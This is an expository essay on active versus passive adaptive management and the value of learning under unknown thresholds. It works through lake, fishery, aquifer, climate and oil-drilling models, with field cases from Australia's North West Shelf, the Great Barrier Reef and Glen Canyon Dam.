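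Experimenting is worthwhile at some concentrations whenever $\pi$ is between about 0.4 and 1. Adding extra phosphorus to learn is worthwhile only at intermediate concentrations and when $\pi$ is between 0.45 and 0.95. If she gives the low threshold a probability of 0.4 or less, the two policies are the same.

The expected gain from the active policy is below about 0.14 per cent of the lake's total value for every belief and starting concentration that Bond and Loomis plotted. For each threshold, they also ran 1,000 simulations, each covering a hundred years.

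| True threshold | Average value, passive | Average value, active | Share of runs in which active did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.870 | 6.872 | 45% |
| 0.7 | 22.021 | 22.050 | 89% |

The true threshold changes the total by a factor of three. The choice of policy hardly changes it, mainly because both of the manager's targets, 0.51 and 0.68, are in the range where she learns. In one simulation with the high threshold, both managers were almost 99 per cent certain of it after four years, so the active manager had learned no more by experimenting than the passive one had without it.

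Mistakes are also easy to undo in this model. If the threshold is 0.7 and the concentration reaches 0.8, one year without added phosphorus lowers it to about 0.3 on average, even with recycling. The small gain is therefore weak evidence about lakes that would take decades to recover. In such a lake, an experiment that went wrong would do more harm, but there would also be more benefit in not crossing the threshold by accident.

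### Why active policies gain so little

Bond and Loomis's result is typical. LaRiviere and colleagues found four simulation studies in which active management was expected to gain between 0.1 and 3 per cent over passive management. The four are the lake study, Springborn and Sanchirico's fishery study, a 2014 analysis by Paul Fackler, and Rout, Hauser and Possingham's *Optimal Adaptive Management for the Translocation of a Threatened Species* (2009), which concerns moving animals or plants to new sites. LaRiviere and colleagues think that active policies in these models mostly bring the same information sooner, which is worth only a little.

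The two Ricker curves suggest another reason. With even odds between them, a passive manager would move from 1 million spawners to about 1.27 million, which gives the largest average catch, 1.78 million. If she were simply told the true curve, her average catch would rise to 1.88 million, or 6 per cent more. An active policy has to give up some catch to get this information and wait for it, so it can gain only part of that 6 per cent. Walters notes that for typical salmon curves, catches stay within 10 per cent of the maximum as long as the number of spawners is within about 30 per cent of the best one. He says productive stocks must be able to tolerate such errors, because otherwise few would be left.

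The gain from active management also depends on how future rewards are discounted. Moore, Hauser and McCarthy (2008), in *How we value the future affects our desire to learn*, point out that a constant discount rate makes distant rewards count for almost nothing, so active management rarely gains much, especially if learning is slow. At 5 per cent a year, a benefit fifty years away keeps only 9 per cent of its value. But Bond and Loomis used a rate of about 1 per cent and still found only a small gain, because their manager soon learns the truth under either policy and a few better years at the start add little to the value of an endless future.

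These explanations don't apply if the passive manager would never learn. LaRiviere and colleagues note that in Springborn and Sanchirico's model the extra returns are small unless the manager has to depart from the passive policy to learn. The range of 0.1 to 3 per cent comes from models in which passive managers mostly learn anyway, so it is weak evidence about a project that a passive manager would never start, or about irreversible damage.

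### Active management as insurance

A small average gain from active management can include large gains in a few cases. LaRiviere and colleagues support this point with Michael Springborn's 2014 study of invasive species, in which switching from passive to active management most often led to a small loss. But in a smaller share of cases, the manager's initial beliefs were badly wrong, and exploring uncovered the error before it became very costly. LaRiviere and colleagues suggest treating active management as a form of insurance.

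Suppose, with invented numbers, that passive management is worth 100 in nine cases out of ten and 60 in the tenth, where the manager's beliefs are badly wrong. Active management is worth 99 and 80 in the same cases. The averages are 96 and 97.1, so active management gains only 1.1 per cent on average, even though it gains a third when the manager's beliefs are badly wrong.

That average already includes the tenth case, so a manager who cares only about averages can't count the protection again as insurance. The insurance argument needs her to be either risk averse or overconfident. If she minds every halving of the payoff equally, however much she starts with, the gain rises from 1.1 to 2 per cent. Such risk aversion makes more sense for a town that depends on one fishery than for a government with hundreds of lakes, where good and bad results tend to cancel out. If she is overconfident,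 and her beliefs are badly wrong three times in ten instead of once, the active policy gains 6 per cent. Studies that draw the truth from the manager's own beliefs cannot detect this advantage, because they assume she is right about how often she is wrong.

In Bond and Loomis's lake model, probing doesn't work as insurance, because nearly all of the gain comes when the threshold is high, which is the good case. When the threshold is low, the active policy does worse in more than half of the runs, because its experiments add pollution to a lake that is already recycling phosphorus. Results also vary slightly more under the active policy than the passive one. Whether probing protects against the bad case depends on what the probe does in that case. Leaving extra fish in the sea reduces the catch somewhat at worst, but adding phosphorus to a lake can cause the harm that the manager wants to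 avoid.

An active policy would not have protected Peterson and colleagues' manager either. Her two models differ by the same amount of recycling at every phosphorus concentration, so she would learn no more about which is right at one concentration than at another. She needed a third model, in which recycling starts at a threshold.

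## Management experiments in real fisheries and rivers

The First World War reduced fishing in the North Sea, and the effect on the stocks showed that fleets had been overfishing them. Sainsbury (1991), in *Application of an experimental approach to management of a tropical multispecies fishery*, cites this accidental lesson as passive learning and argues that managers can sometimes gain by creating such contrasts on purpose. Doing so is the active form of adaptive management, in which people manage a natural resource and use the results to revise their beliefs about it. Rist, in *Adaptive management where are we now*, traces the approach to C. S. Holling and Carl Walters in the mid-1970s, when attempts to predict resources by modelling had proved frustrating.

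### Closing trawling grounds on Australia's North West Shelf

Taiwanese trawlers began fishing the North West Shelf, off tropical Western Australia, in 1972. Between the early 1960s and 1983, the total weight of fish there stayed about the same, but the share made up of emperors and snappers fell from roughly half to a tenth. The share made up of threadfin bream and lizardfish grew from a tenth to a quarter. The trawls also seemed to have removed many of the large sponges and soft corals on the seabed. The Taiwanese fleet could sell bream for as much as snapper, but Australian trap fishers needed emperors and snappers, and could expand only if those fish came back.

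Sainsbury had four explanations for the change, all consistent with the records. The table shows what the shelf would be worth under each explanation, in millions of Australian dollars, if traps replaced trawls. Heavy trap fishing is three times as intense as moderate trap fishing.

| Why emperors and snappers declined | Moderate trap fishing | Heavy trap fishing |
|---|---|---|
| Trawlers overfished stocks that grow back slowly | 57 | 27 |
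| The same, and their decline let bream and lizardfish increase | 57 | 27 |
| Bream and lizardfish also held them back | 54–85 | 29–33 |
| Trawls destroyed the seabed habitat they need | 71–74 | 137–149 |

The first three explanations all favoured moderate trap fishing, so telling them apart had no value. The useful question was whether the fish depended on habitat that trawls destroyed. Photographs from 1983 suggested that they might, since emperors appeared in 2.1 per cent of pictures showing large sponges or corals and in 0.3 per cent of the others.

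Sainsbury gave the four explanations equal weight and assumed an even chance that a trap fishery could expand in such a remote region. He compared several strategies, including a five-year experiment with two years of closure followed by three years of moderate trap fishing.

| Strategy | Expected value (millions of Australian dollars) |
|---|---|
| Continue trawling | 10.0 |
| Switch to moderate trap fishing at once | 35.4 |
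| Trawl for five more years with annual surveys, then choose | 35.6 |
| Experiment on the whole shelf, then choose | 37.4 |
| Experiment on half the shelf and trawl the rest, then choose | 40.6 |
| Know the truth at once | 45.8 |

The experiment on half the shelf was worth about 15 per cent more than the best immediate switch, compared with gains of 0.1 to 3 per cent in the simulation studies of active management. Managers would have learned very little from more years of trawling. Experiments shorter than about five years too often pointed to the wrong explanation, and after about 15 years the extra certainty usually cost more than it was worth.

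State managers liked the proposal, but federal managers were at first content with trawling. Together they closed one area to foreign trawlers in 1985 and another in 1987, and left a third open. They never formally adopted adaptive management and acted partly for other reasons, but the result closely resembled a plan that had done well in Sainsbury's analysis. Fish increased in the closed areas, and in 1988 Australian trawlers moved in to catch them, which the analysis did not account for. Managers then confined these trawlers to the east to keep some ground untrawled.

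An analysis in 1997 found some increase in seabed life and the fish that live among it, as the habitat explanation predicted. But *Long-term recovery of trawled marine communities* (Keesing, Althaus and colleagues, 2021) reports that the record was still too short to show whether the recovery would be complete. Sainsbury's habitat model had assumed that sponges take six to ten years to grow to 25 centimetres, which is longer than the five-year experiment.

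Keesing and colleagues surveyed 100 sites in 2017. Sponges were about as dense as in 1963 and denser than in the mid-1990s, and the region had largely recovered. The results for individual areas fit the theory less well. Fish increased in an area where trawling was still fairly heavy. They did not increase significantly in an area closed since 1998, which Keesing and colleagues suggest never had much seabed habitat to recover. Fish declined, for unknown reasons, in an area largely inside a marine park.

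The survey is good evidence that most of the damage was reversible within about 25 years. It is weaker evidence that habitat was the cause, because less fishing would have increased fish numbers anyway. Only three areas were under different rules, so the effect of a closure is also hard to separate from local differences.

### Opening protected reefs on the Great Barrier Reef

Researchers on the Great Barrier Reef could experiment on many separate reefs. Coral trout, the main catch of the line fishery, were more abundant, larger and older on reefs closed to fishing than on nearby open ones. But nobody had comparable surveys from before the closures, so the closed reefs might always have held more fish. *The Effects of Line Fishing on the Great Barrier Reef* (Mapstone, Davies and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment that tested this by opening some of the closed reefs to fishing.

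The experiment used 24 reefs in four groups of six, spread over about half the length of the Great Barrier Reef. In each group, four reefs had been closed for 10 to 12 years and two had always been open.

| Reefs in each group | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Two closed reefs | Stayed closed for comparison |
| Two closed reefs | Opened for one year, one in 1997 and one in 1999, then closed again |
| Two open reefs | Fished harder for one year, one in 1997 and one in 1999, then closed for five years |

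Divers counted the fish every year from 1995, and commercial fishers caught samples with standard gear. Staggering the treatments helped because a cyclone about 1,000 kilometres across hit the region just as the first reefs opened, and catch rates changed over a wide area. If researchers had treated every reef in 1997, they would have had more trouble separating the effects of fishing from those of the storm.

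By 2000, fishing had reduced the target species on the newly opened reefs to levels similar to those on the surrounding open reefs. This decline is much better evidence that the closures had protected fish than the original comparison was. The researchers also thought the prey of coral trout might increase once fishers removed the trout, but the evidence for this was inconsistent and unconvincing.

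The trial opened only eight protected reefs, while the project's computer model of the fishery covered nearly 4,000 reef populations of coral trout. In that model, closing more reefs did most to protect spawning fish, and reducing fishing did most to improve catches on the reefs that stayed open. The Fishing and Fisheries Research Centre later extended the model to the red throat emperor, the fishery's second main species, and used it to compare further management plans.

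Even so, nine years passed between the first proposal in 1988 and the first treatment. Some conservation groups objected to opening protected reefs, and some fishers objected to closing open ones. The plan went through public meetings and a national review, and the Australian Parliament had to amend the zoning rules before the experiment could start. An international panel reviewed the experiment before the second round of openings.

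### Stranding trout below Glen Canyon Dam

Non-native trout breed just below Glen Canyon Dam, which is on the Colorado River upstream of the Grand Canyon. Some move to a stretch about 125 kilometres downstream, where they eat and compete with young humpback chub, a threatened native fish. Managers can remove adult trout from that stretch by electrofishing, which stuns the fish with an electric current. They can also try to kill young trout near the dam by changing its releases. Once each in May, June and July, operators would release 20,000 cubic feet of water per second for three days to draw young trout into newly flooded shallows, then cut the flow to 5,000 for six hours to strand them.

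*Timing, uncertainty, and opportunity cost* (Donovan, Bair and colleagues, 2026) calculates when such releases are worthwhile. A year's releases would cost 250,000 to 650,000 dollars in lost hydropower value, depending on electricity prices, and would kill between 10 and 50 per cent of the young trout. A year of removals costs about 450,000 dollars and kills 28 per cent of the adult trout in the chub's stretch of river.

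In their model, the manager knows the number of adult chub and the numbers of adult trout upstream and downstream. Each year she chooses releases, removals, both or neither. She wants the cheapest policy that always gives the chub at least a 90 per cent chance of staying above 4,000 adults for the next 20 years. Falling to 4,000 counts as irreversible. Standard methods cannot handle a condition that covers the next 20 years, so Donovan and colleagues replace it with a penalty for reaching 4,000. They then search for the smallest penalty that leads her to meet the original condition.

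The manager controls rainbow trout almost entirely through removals. She can put these off until the trout become a threat, whereas releases cost money well before they bring any benefit, because young trout take about two years to reach the chub. She uses releases only when trout are very abundant, chub are scarce and she is already removing trout. Counting the young trout before deciding lowers her expected costs by only 5 per cent. Brown trout, which are becoming more common, do about seven times as much harm per fish, and with the same counts she uses releases against them about every other year.

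Donovan and colleagues therefore tested experimentation in the brown trout case, where knowing how well releases work should matter most. The manager suspends removals and makes experimental releases until she learns how effective they are. Each year of releases has about a one-in-three chance of showing this. She can make releases every year, or only when young trout are especially numerous, which happens about one year in four. Both schedules need about three years of releases on average, but the second spreads them over about twelve years.

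Without experiments, the expected cost of protecting the chub is 1.6 million dollars. The selective programme saves 7.5 per cent of this if a year's releases cost 350,000 dollars, and 23 per cent if they cost 250,000. It does not pay at the central estimate of 450,000. Annual releases lose money at every price considered, though at the lowest the loss is close to zero. The manager quickly learns how well they work, but she has little use for this knowledge because the first few releases reduce the trout so much that she seldom needs more, even if they work very well.

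The chub meet the 90 per cent goal under both programmes even if releases work as badly as anyone expects, so the experiment risks money rather than the species. The comparison may also be biased against the selective programme, because the model assumes that releases are equally likely to give an answer in any year, although their results are clearer when young trout are numerous.

Donovan and colleagues conclude that learning by doing is likely to be worthwhile only when established measures are weak or costly, or when conditions are so bad that the manager needs both approaches. They still consider the selective programme sensible, because it would cost about the same as not experimenting and the knowledge would be useful later.

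The newer threat of smallmouth bass comes closer to those conditions. As the reservoir has fallen, warmer water has passed through the dam, carrying the bass with it and helping them breed downstream. In 2024 and 2025, operators released cold water from the bottom of the reservoir, bypassing the turbines at significant cost in lost power. They modified the releases in both years to reach the target temperature as cheaply as possible.

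### Why most programmes never run an experiment

In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007), Walters reviewed more than 100 attempts at adaptive management. Most had failed in the sense that nobody ever ran an experiment. Walters traced most of the failures to three causes: agencies lacked the resources for the extra monitoring, decision-makers were unwilling to admit uncertainty, and no one would take on the hard work of planning and leading a complex new programme.

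Other accounts are similar. In Sustainable Fisheries UW's *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, a scientist involved in adaptive management efforts estimated that perhaps 10 out of 50 had led to some change in policy. Managers took the experimental results seriously in only a few, all of which had strong involvement from fishers or other interested groups. This is one person's estimate and may include some of the cases Walters counted. The review *Adaptive management of biological systems* also describes improvements in biodiversity from adaptive management as rare.

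The cost of monitoring can be an obstacle even when an experiment is worthwhile. On the North West Shelf, the annual survey would cost 300,000 Australian dollars, while the foreign trawlers paid only 500,000 a year for access. Most of the expected gain would go to a trap fishery that might never develop, so the government could lose money on an experiment that benefited the country.

Reluctance to take risks was plainly important on the Great Barrier Reef, where the plan to open eight reefs for a year each needed an act of Parliament. Such reluctance is more reasonable when an endangered species has done well under existing management and an experiment would change the conditions it depends on. If the species died out, managers could not use what they had learned to save it. But this objection does not apply to every experiment involving a threatened species, as the case of the chub shows.

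Some programmes may also have stopped because the information was not worth its cost. In *Two-step adaptive management for choosing between two management actions*, Moore, Walker and colleagues study a manager who has a fixed budget for testing two actions and then carrying out the better one. As results become noisier, she should at first spend a larger share of the budget on testing, but beyond a certain point she should spend nothing, because a useful test would leave too little money to act on the answer. The best amount of testing can also drop suddenly from a large trial to none after a small change in the budget or in the expected difference between the two actions.

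The number of abandoned programmes therefore does not show how many good experiments managers missed. At Glen Canyon, learning may be worth too little to justify an experiment when electricity is expensive. On the North West Shelf, however, continued trawling had about a quarter of the expected value of the best experiment, so institutional reluctance explains the federal managers' first response better than a low value of learning does.

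Sainsbury acknowledged that the shelf was unusually suitable for an experiment. The existing fishery was worth little, its fleet could fish elsewhere, and the fish were short-lived enough to respond quickly. Few fisheries could justify closing such large areas. But managers often change net mesh sizes, catch quotas and fishing seasons anyway, and Sainsbury suggested introducing these changes in ways that would test whether they work.

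## Unknown thresholds and harm that appears late

Managers of the North West Shelf could see what trawling had done, and most of the damage healed after they closed the grounds. Damage to a coastal aquifer can be harder to reverse. If people pump out fresh water faster than nature replaces it, the water level falls, and below some critical level seawater may suddenly enter the aquifer and make it useless for a long time. Managers rarely know that level because they know too little about underground flows. In *Endangered aquifers*, Tsur and Zemel (2002) work out how much managers should pump.

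### When the only warning is the catastrophe

If managers lower the water to a new level and nothing happens, they know that the critical level is lower, so every level they have already tried is safe. This is true only because Tsur and Zemel assume that the critical level never moves and that seawater enters as soon as the water reaches it. Managers in their model also get no earlier sign of trouble. If salt seeped in gradually, they could monitor it and pump less before it did much harm.

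Managers who knew the critical level would stop just short of it and never suffer the damage, so the size of the damage would not affect their decisions. When they don't know the level, they may trigger the catastrophe by accident, so the size of the damage matters a great deal to what they decide.

An invented example shows how far they should go. A planner chooses the level of some activity, from 0 to 1. A safe level $Q$ earns $Q$ a year forever. If she goes above an unknown threshold, catastrophe follows at once and she earns nothing from then on. She thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so going from 0 to $Q$ brings catastrophe with probability $Q$. Her expected yearly earnings are

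$$Q(1-Q),$$

which is largest at $Q$ = 0.5. She should accept an even chance of losing everything in order to earn 0.5 a year if she survives.

Suppose she is already safe at some level and considers going up by 0.01. At 0.4, the remaining range is 0.6, so she has a 1-in-60 chance of losing the 0.4 she now earns. The expected loss is about 0.007 a year, less than the 0.01 she stands to gain. At 0.6, the chance is 1 in 40 and the expected loss is 0.015, so she should stay where she is. She has no reason to go back down either, since she knows that 0.6 is safe.

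A planner who starts below 0.5 should therefore rise to 0.5, and one who is already safely above it should stay there. Tsur and Zemel find the same pattern in the aquifer, where managers should keep the water at its present level if it lies within a certain interval. Most models of renewable resources instead predict a single best long-run level, whatever the starting point. With an unknown threshold, two planners who once had the same beliefs can both be right to settle at different levels, because one of them inherited the results of riskier earlier decisions.

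Surviving raises the planner's expected earnings but doesn't change her plan. Once she has reached 0.3 safely, her expected earnings from going to $Q$ become $Q(1-Q)/0.7$. Dividing by 0.7 raises the value of every option in the same proportion, so the best stopping point is still 0.5. Tsur and Zemel prove more generally that a plan fixed at the start does as well as one that the manager revises along the way. In their model, the manager approaches the planned stopping level ever more slowly without quite reaching it, so if the critical level lies beyond that point, the manager never finds out that the plan was safe.

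Catastrophe may also bring a loss of its own, on top of the lost earnings. If that loss is $L$ and the discount rate is $\delta$, the planner maximises

$$\frac{Q(1-Q)}{\delta}-LQ, \quad\text{which gives}\quad Q=\frac{1-\delta L}{2}.$$

At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a loss of 4 lowers the stopping point from 0.5 to 0.4, and a loss of 10 lowers it to 0.25. A loss of 20, which is the present value of earning 1 a year forever, rules out any trial. So she should not start if catastrophe could cost as much as the activity could ever earn. Tsur and Zemel likewise find that managers should never lower the water if the expected damage is high enough.

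If this planner could learn the threshold from elsewhere, she could go right up to it and would expect 0.5 a year instead of 0.25. If researchers will find it in ten years, catastrophe brings no extra loss and the discount rate is 5 per cent, she should go only to about 0.28 in the meantime. As in Arrow and Fisher's argument, the prospect of independent learning makes the irreversible step less attractive, though here it makes the trial smaller instead of ruling it out.

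### Why smaller steps do not lower the total risk

It is tempting to think that the planner could make the climb to 0.5 safer by taking it in ten steps of 0.05. The first step has a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. The last, from 0.45 to 0.5, has a chance of about 9 per cent, because the threshold must lie in the range that remains. Her chance of surviving all ten is

$$\frac{0.95}{1}\times\frac{0.90}{0.95}\times\dots\times\frac{0.50}{0.55}=0.5,$$

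the same as if she had made the climb in one leap. Either way she passes every level between 0 and 0.5, and the threshold is at one of them or it isn't.

A smaller trial did less damage in the valley, but here a step of 0.01 that crosses the threshold is as ruinous as a step of 0.5. She also gains nothing by pausing between steps, because only the catastrophe would make her stop, and by then stopping is no use. Going slowly postpones both the risk and the earnings. She can lower the total risk only by stopping at a lower level.

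Small steps do help if something is left to save after the threshold. Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues (2025), in *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points*, study someone who extracts a resource and can go on using what remains after it tips into a worse state. In some cases she would like to extract a large amount at once, but she might overshoot the tipping point and waste reserves that would still have been worth something. No policy achieves the best result in these cases, but she can come as close to it as she likes by extracting continuously at a very high rate, so that she finds the tipping point quickly and can stop there.

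Reserves in this model also rise and fall at random. While they are above their lowest level so far, the decision-maker is in no danger and learns nothing about the tipping point. A random fall can take reserves to a new low even if she extracts nothing, so she sometimes tests the tipping point without choosing to.

### When the manager can repair a crossing

Some threshold crossings can be reversed. Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello (2014), in *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold*, consider a manager who can pay to reverse the damage and then choose a new level of pollution. Unlike the planner in the last example, she can use what she learned from the crossing.

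Suppose the planner can pay $c$ to repair a crossing and return to the highest level she knows to be safe. She knows that the threshold lies somewhere in a range of width $w$ above that level. Going up by $s$ earns $s$ more every year if it is safe and costs $c$ if it is not, so the step is worth

$$\left(1-\frac{s}{w}\right)\frac{s}{\delta}-\frac{s}{w}\,c.$$

For small enough steps, this is positive whenever $w$ is greater than $\delta c$. With a discount rate of 5 per cent and a repair cost of 4, she should keep experimenting until she has narrowed the range to 0.2.

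Suppose she goes from 0 to 0.4 and crosses the threshold. She pays 4 and now knows that it lies between 0 and 0.4. Going up by 0.1 has a three-in-four chance of earning 0.1 a year forever, which is worth 2, and a one-in-four chance of costing her another 4. The expected gain is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so she should try again. If the threshold is at 0.05, she will cross it a second time. Groeneveld and colleagues also find that the best sequence of experiments can cross the same threshold several times. The size of a step now matters, because she learns more precisely where the threshold is if she crosses it with a small step.

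In their model, the manager experiments less as the discount rate rises, because the benefits of knowing the threshold come later. But experimentation does not simply fall as repairs become more expensive. One likely reason is that when repairs cost almost nothing, even a manager who ignores learning would pollute freely, so learning adds little, and when repairs cost a great deal, neither that manager nor one who values learning takes the risk.

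Whether a manager can repair the damage also matters when avoiding the event at a water level in the past does not show that the level is safe. Tsur and Zemel consider events that depend partly on chance, such as polluted water from a nearby source entering the aquifer. The manager may keep the water at one level for years without harm and still suffer the event at that level the next year. If the event would end pumping for good and is equally likely at every water level, she should pump more than if there were no danger, because holding back would not make the event less likely and she might lose the water she had saved. *Pollution control in an uncertain environment* (1998) similarly finds that the threat of an irreversible event can lead to more pollution, while the threat of a reversible one generally leads to less.

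### Harm that is already on its way

In the models discussed so far, catastrophe strikes as soon as the planner crosses the threshold. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, add a delay between the two events. They compare the planner to a skater who goes further out on thinning ice. The first crack means the ice will break, but the skater can still turn back before it does, and will suffer less if the shore is close. In their model, the planner never notices crossing the threshold. Past warming may already have triggered a great acceleration in the melting of the Greenland ice sheet, for example, and nobody would know for some time.

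With a delay, a quiet year no longer proves that the present level is safe. Suppose the planner knows that 0.4 is safe and rises to 0.5. The threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the remaining range of 0.6, so the chance that she has crossed it is 0.1/0.6, or 1 in 6. If she has, the catastrophe arrives at a constant rate $\alpha$ of 0.1 a year, which makes the average delay ten years. The chance that a triggered catastrophe still hasn't arrived after $t$ years is $e^{-\alpha t}$. If she has not crossed the threshold, she is certain to see nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a catastrophe is on its way although nothing has happened is

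$$\pi_t=\frac{\pi_0e^{-\alpha t}}{1-\pi_0+\pi_0e^{-\alpha t}},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial chance of 1 in 6. After ten quiet years this is 0.061/0.895, or about 7 per cent. It takes about thirty quiet years to fall to 1 per cent.

Liski and Salanié call this probability the "legacy of the past". It depends on how long ago the planner first reached each level, as the table shows for four ways of getting from 0.4 to 0.5.

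| How the planner rose from 0.4 to 0.5 | Chance that a catastrophe is on its way |
|---|---|
| All at once, just now | 17% |
| Evenly over the past ten years | 11% |
| All at once ten years ago, then no further | 7% |
| Evenly over the past fifty years | 4% |

A planner who has just jumped to 0.5 has learned nothing from the jump, while one who climbed there over fifty years has had decades to see the consequences of most of the levels on the way. In an earlier version of their paper, Liski and Salanié (2020) emphasised that slow histories are therefore more informative than fast ones that end at the same level today. In the third row, one jump followed by ten quiet years leaves less doubt than ten years of small steps, because the planner learns by waiting.

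The chance that 0.5 is above the threshold was 1 in 6 before each of these climbs, and slow steps still don't change it. They also don't let the planner undo a crossing, because she has already locked in the catastrophe by the time it appears. She can use what she learns to decide whether to go further, and she may be able to limit the damage.

### When to press on and when to retreat

If the planner can do nothing to limit the damage, she should take more risk when the catastrophe is delayed. Suppose again that catastrophe leaves her with nothing, but that it arrives on average ten years after she crosses the threshold. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a safe level $Q$ is worth 20$Q$ and an unsafe one is worth about 6.7$Q$, since she goes on earning until the catastrophe comes. If she makes a single rise from 0, her best choice is 0.75 instead of 0.5. She accepts a three-in-four chance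 of eventual ruin because she can expect ten years of earnings first.

A planner who knew she had not yet triggered a catastrophe would stop at 0.6. The planner who has jumped to 0.75 has less to protect, because she may lose everything whatever she does next. Liski and Salanié show that this fatalism is rational whenever the damage depends little on the level she has reached when the catastrophe occurs. In one of their simulations, a planner who puts a high value on economic activity manages an epidemic that may overwhelm the health system. She lets infections rise from 32 to between 50 and 110, allowing more the likelier it is that the collapse is already on its way.

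They also apply the model to a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can emit without triggering a climate catastrophe. If cutting emissions would do little to soften the catastrophe, and the chance that it is already on its way is above a critical value, the best policy in the model is to emit without limit. I would not draw that conclusion about the real climate, because the model has only one threshold and, in this case, assumes that damage rises only slowly with further emissions. Many parts of the real climate might tip at different temperatures, so people who have crossed one threshold still have reason not to cross the next.

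If the damage depends strongly on the planner's level when catastrophe arrives, she should respond to a high legacy by lowering that level. Suppose each unit of emissions earns 1 but adds 15 to the damage if it is still in the air when the catastrophe comes. The chance that a catastrophe is on its way is 1 in 6, so the chance that it comes this year is about 1 in 60. Keeping a unit out of the air for a year saves her 15 if the catastrophe comes, but she then loses the chance to earn 1 from that unit later. The expected saving is 14/60, or about 0.23, while putting off the earnings for a year costs her only 0.05, so she should lower the level.

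With each year that passes without the catastrophe, it becomes less likely and the saving shrinks. After about 17 years the saving no longer covers the cost, and she would rather be back at her old level. Returning takes time, so she should start raising the level earlier. If she can lower and raise it at the same speed, she should lower it for about twelve years and then raise it for another twelve. She should stop at the old level, because it was already higher than she would have chosen if she had started from a low one.

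Liski and Salanié find the same pattern in an epidemic when the planner puts a high value on preventing deaths. She begins with a complete lockdown and gradually relaxes it if the health system does not collapse, until infections return to their original level. A higher legacy lengthens the lockdown but does not change the final level of infections. In the model, both the lockdown and the later return to the original level are right, because years without a collapse have shown that this level was probably safe.

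Liski and Salanié suggest that different beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden was more lenient than Finland and Norway during the Covid-19 pandemic, although the three countries had similar values and health systems. Sweden's state epidemiologist thought the virus was essentially uncontainable, which resembles the fatalistic case. The model fits Finland and Norway less well. Liski and Salanié attribute these countries' strict early lockdowns to a belief that catastrophe could still be prevented. In the model, however, the risk of catastrophe leads a planner to reduce infections only when she fears she may already have triggered it.

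### Tipping points in climate policy

*Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) adds an unknown temperature threshold to a detailed model of the climate and the economy. In the model, crossing the threshold changes the climate permanently, and people learn that every temperature they have already reached is safe. Further emissions make a crossing more likely and may also do more harm once the threshold has been crossed. In the main simulations, possible tipping points raise the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45 per cent and lower peak warming by up to 0.5°C. The published version, *Watch your step* (2014), gives the same figure for peak warming and finds that the effect on the tax grows over time.

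These results depend on the kind of tipping point and on how likely the modeller thinks a crossing is. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* warns that the increase in the cost of carbon depends on such assumptions, so it supports precaution in general but not a universal multiplier. The assumption that past temperatures are safe is also doubtful for slow parts of the climate such as ice sheets, but dropping it does not necessarily justify a higher tax. In Liski and Salanié's simple climate model, a greater fear that a catastrophe is on its way can justify either more or fewer emissions, depending on how much a smaller stock of carbon would reduce the damage.

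Economists also disagree about how expected learning should affect climate policy today. Webster, in *The Curious Role of "Learning" in Climate Policy*, shows that expected learning can justify either stricter or looser emissions limits now. Hwang, Reynès and Tol, in *The effect of learning on climate policy under fat-tailed risk*, find that it justifies looser ones. The decision-maker in their model does not know how much warming a given amount of carbon will cause, and gives extreme values a fairly high probability. Without learning, she cuts emissions heavily to guard against the extremes. She cuts less if she expects to learn, and the difference is larger when the extremes weigh more heavily.

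That argument is weaker for tipping points. People can learn how sensitive the climate is from gradual warming and adjust their emissions, but they may find a threshold only by crossing it. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, studies with realistic assumptions also typically find that the irreversibility of emissions outweighs the benefit of waiting for information, which supports a near-term carbon tax.

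Even after a threshold has been crossed, the crossing may be hard to recognise. Tankov and De Angelis, in *Climate risks, tipping points and emission reduction*, model a society that is reluctant to cut emissions before a tipping point but wants to avoid the physical risks that follow one. The society does not know how much carbon it can still emit before reaching the tipping point, and because its measurements are noisy, it does not know whether it has already passed it. Its best policy alternates between strict and lax periods as the perceived chance of having crossed the threshold rises and falls.

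## Learning from risks that others take

In the models so far, one planner runs the trial, pays for it and uses the result. But a company that strikes oil can rarely hide it from its neighbours for long. The company learns only by drilling, while its neighbours learn whether or not they drill, so the learning is dependent for the company and independent for them. Waiting becomes valuable again for each company, as long as one of the others drills.

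### Two companies and an untested field

Suppose two companies hold neighbouring tracts, and it is equally likely that both tracts have oil or that neither does. A well earns 4 if it finds oil and loses 2 if it doesn't. A company with no neighbour would drill, since it expects 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. But if one of the two neighbours drills first, the other can wait one period and drill only if the first finds oil. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.8.

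Each company would therefore drill if it were alone, but would prefer the other to go first. Their combined total is highest, at 2.8, if one drills at once and the other waits for the result. If both wait, they lose a period and learn nothing.

Hendricks and Porter, in *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, model this as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side hopes to outwait the other. Let $V$ be the value of drilling now, $W$ the value of deciding after the neighbour's well, and $\beta$ the discount factor. A company is indifferent between drilling and waiting if its neighbour drills in the current period with probability

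$$q=\frac{(1-\beta)V}{\beta(W-V)}.$$

Here $V$ is 1 and $W$ is 2, so in equilibrium each company drills with probability one in nine each period. Each expects a payoff of only 1, the same as if it had no neighbour, because the losses from delay cancel the 0.8 that one of them could have gained from the other's well.

The difference $W-V$ is the expected loss that a company avoids by going second. The more a failed trial costs, the longer both companies wait. If the loss from a dry well were 3 instead of 2, each company would drill with a probability of only about 4 per cent per period. If the loss were 5, a company would expect −0.5 from going first, so neither would ever drill. Yet drilling one well and then using the result to decide about the other would be worth −0.5 + 1.8 = 1.3 to the two companies together.

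### Why a group tries too little

In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) extended the problem to many players who can go on experimenting. Since everyone learns from every trial, each player has a reason to leave the trials to others. But a player may experiment more now to bring forward later trials by others, from which she will learn. Economists call this the encouragement effect.

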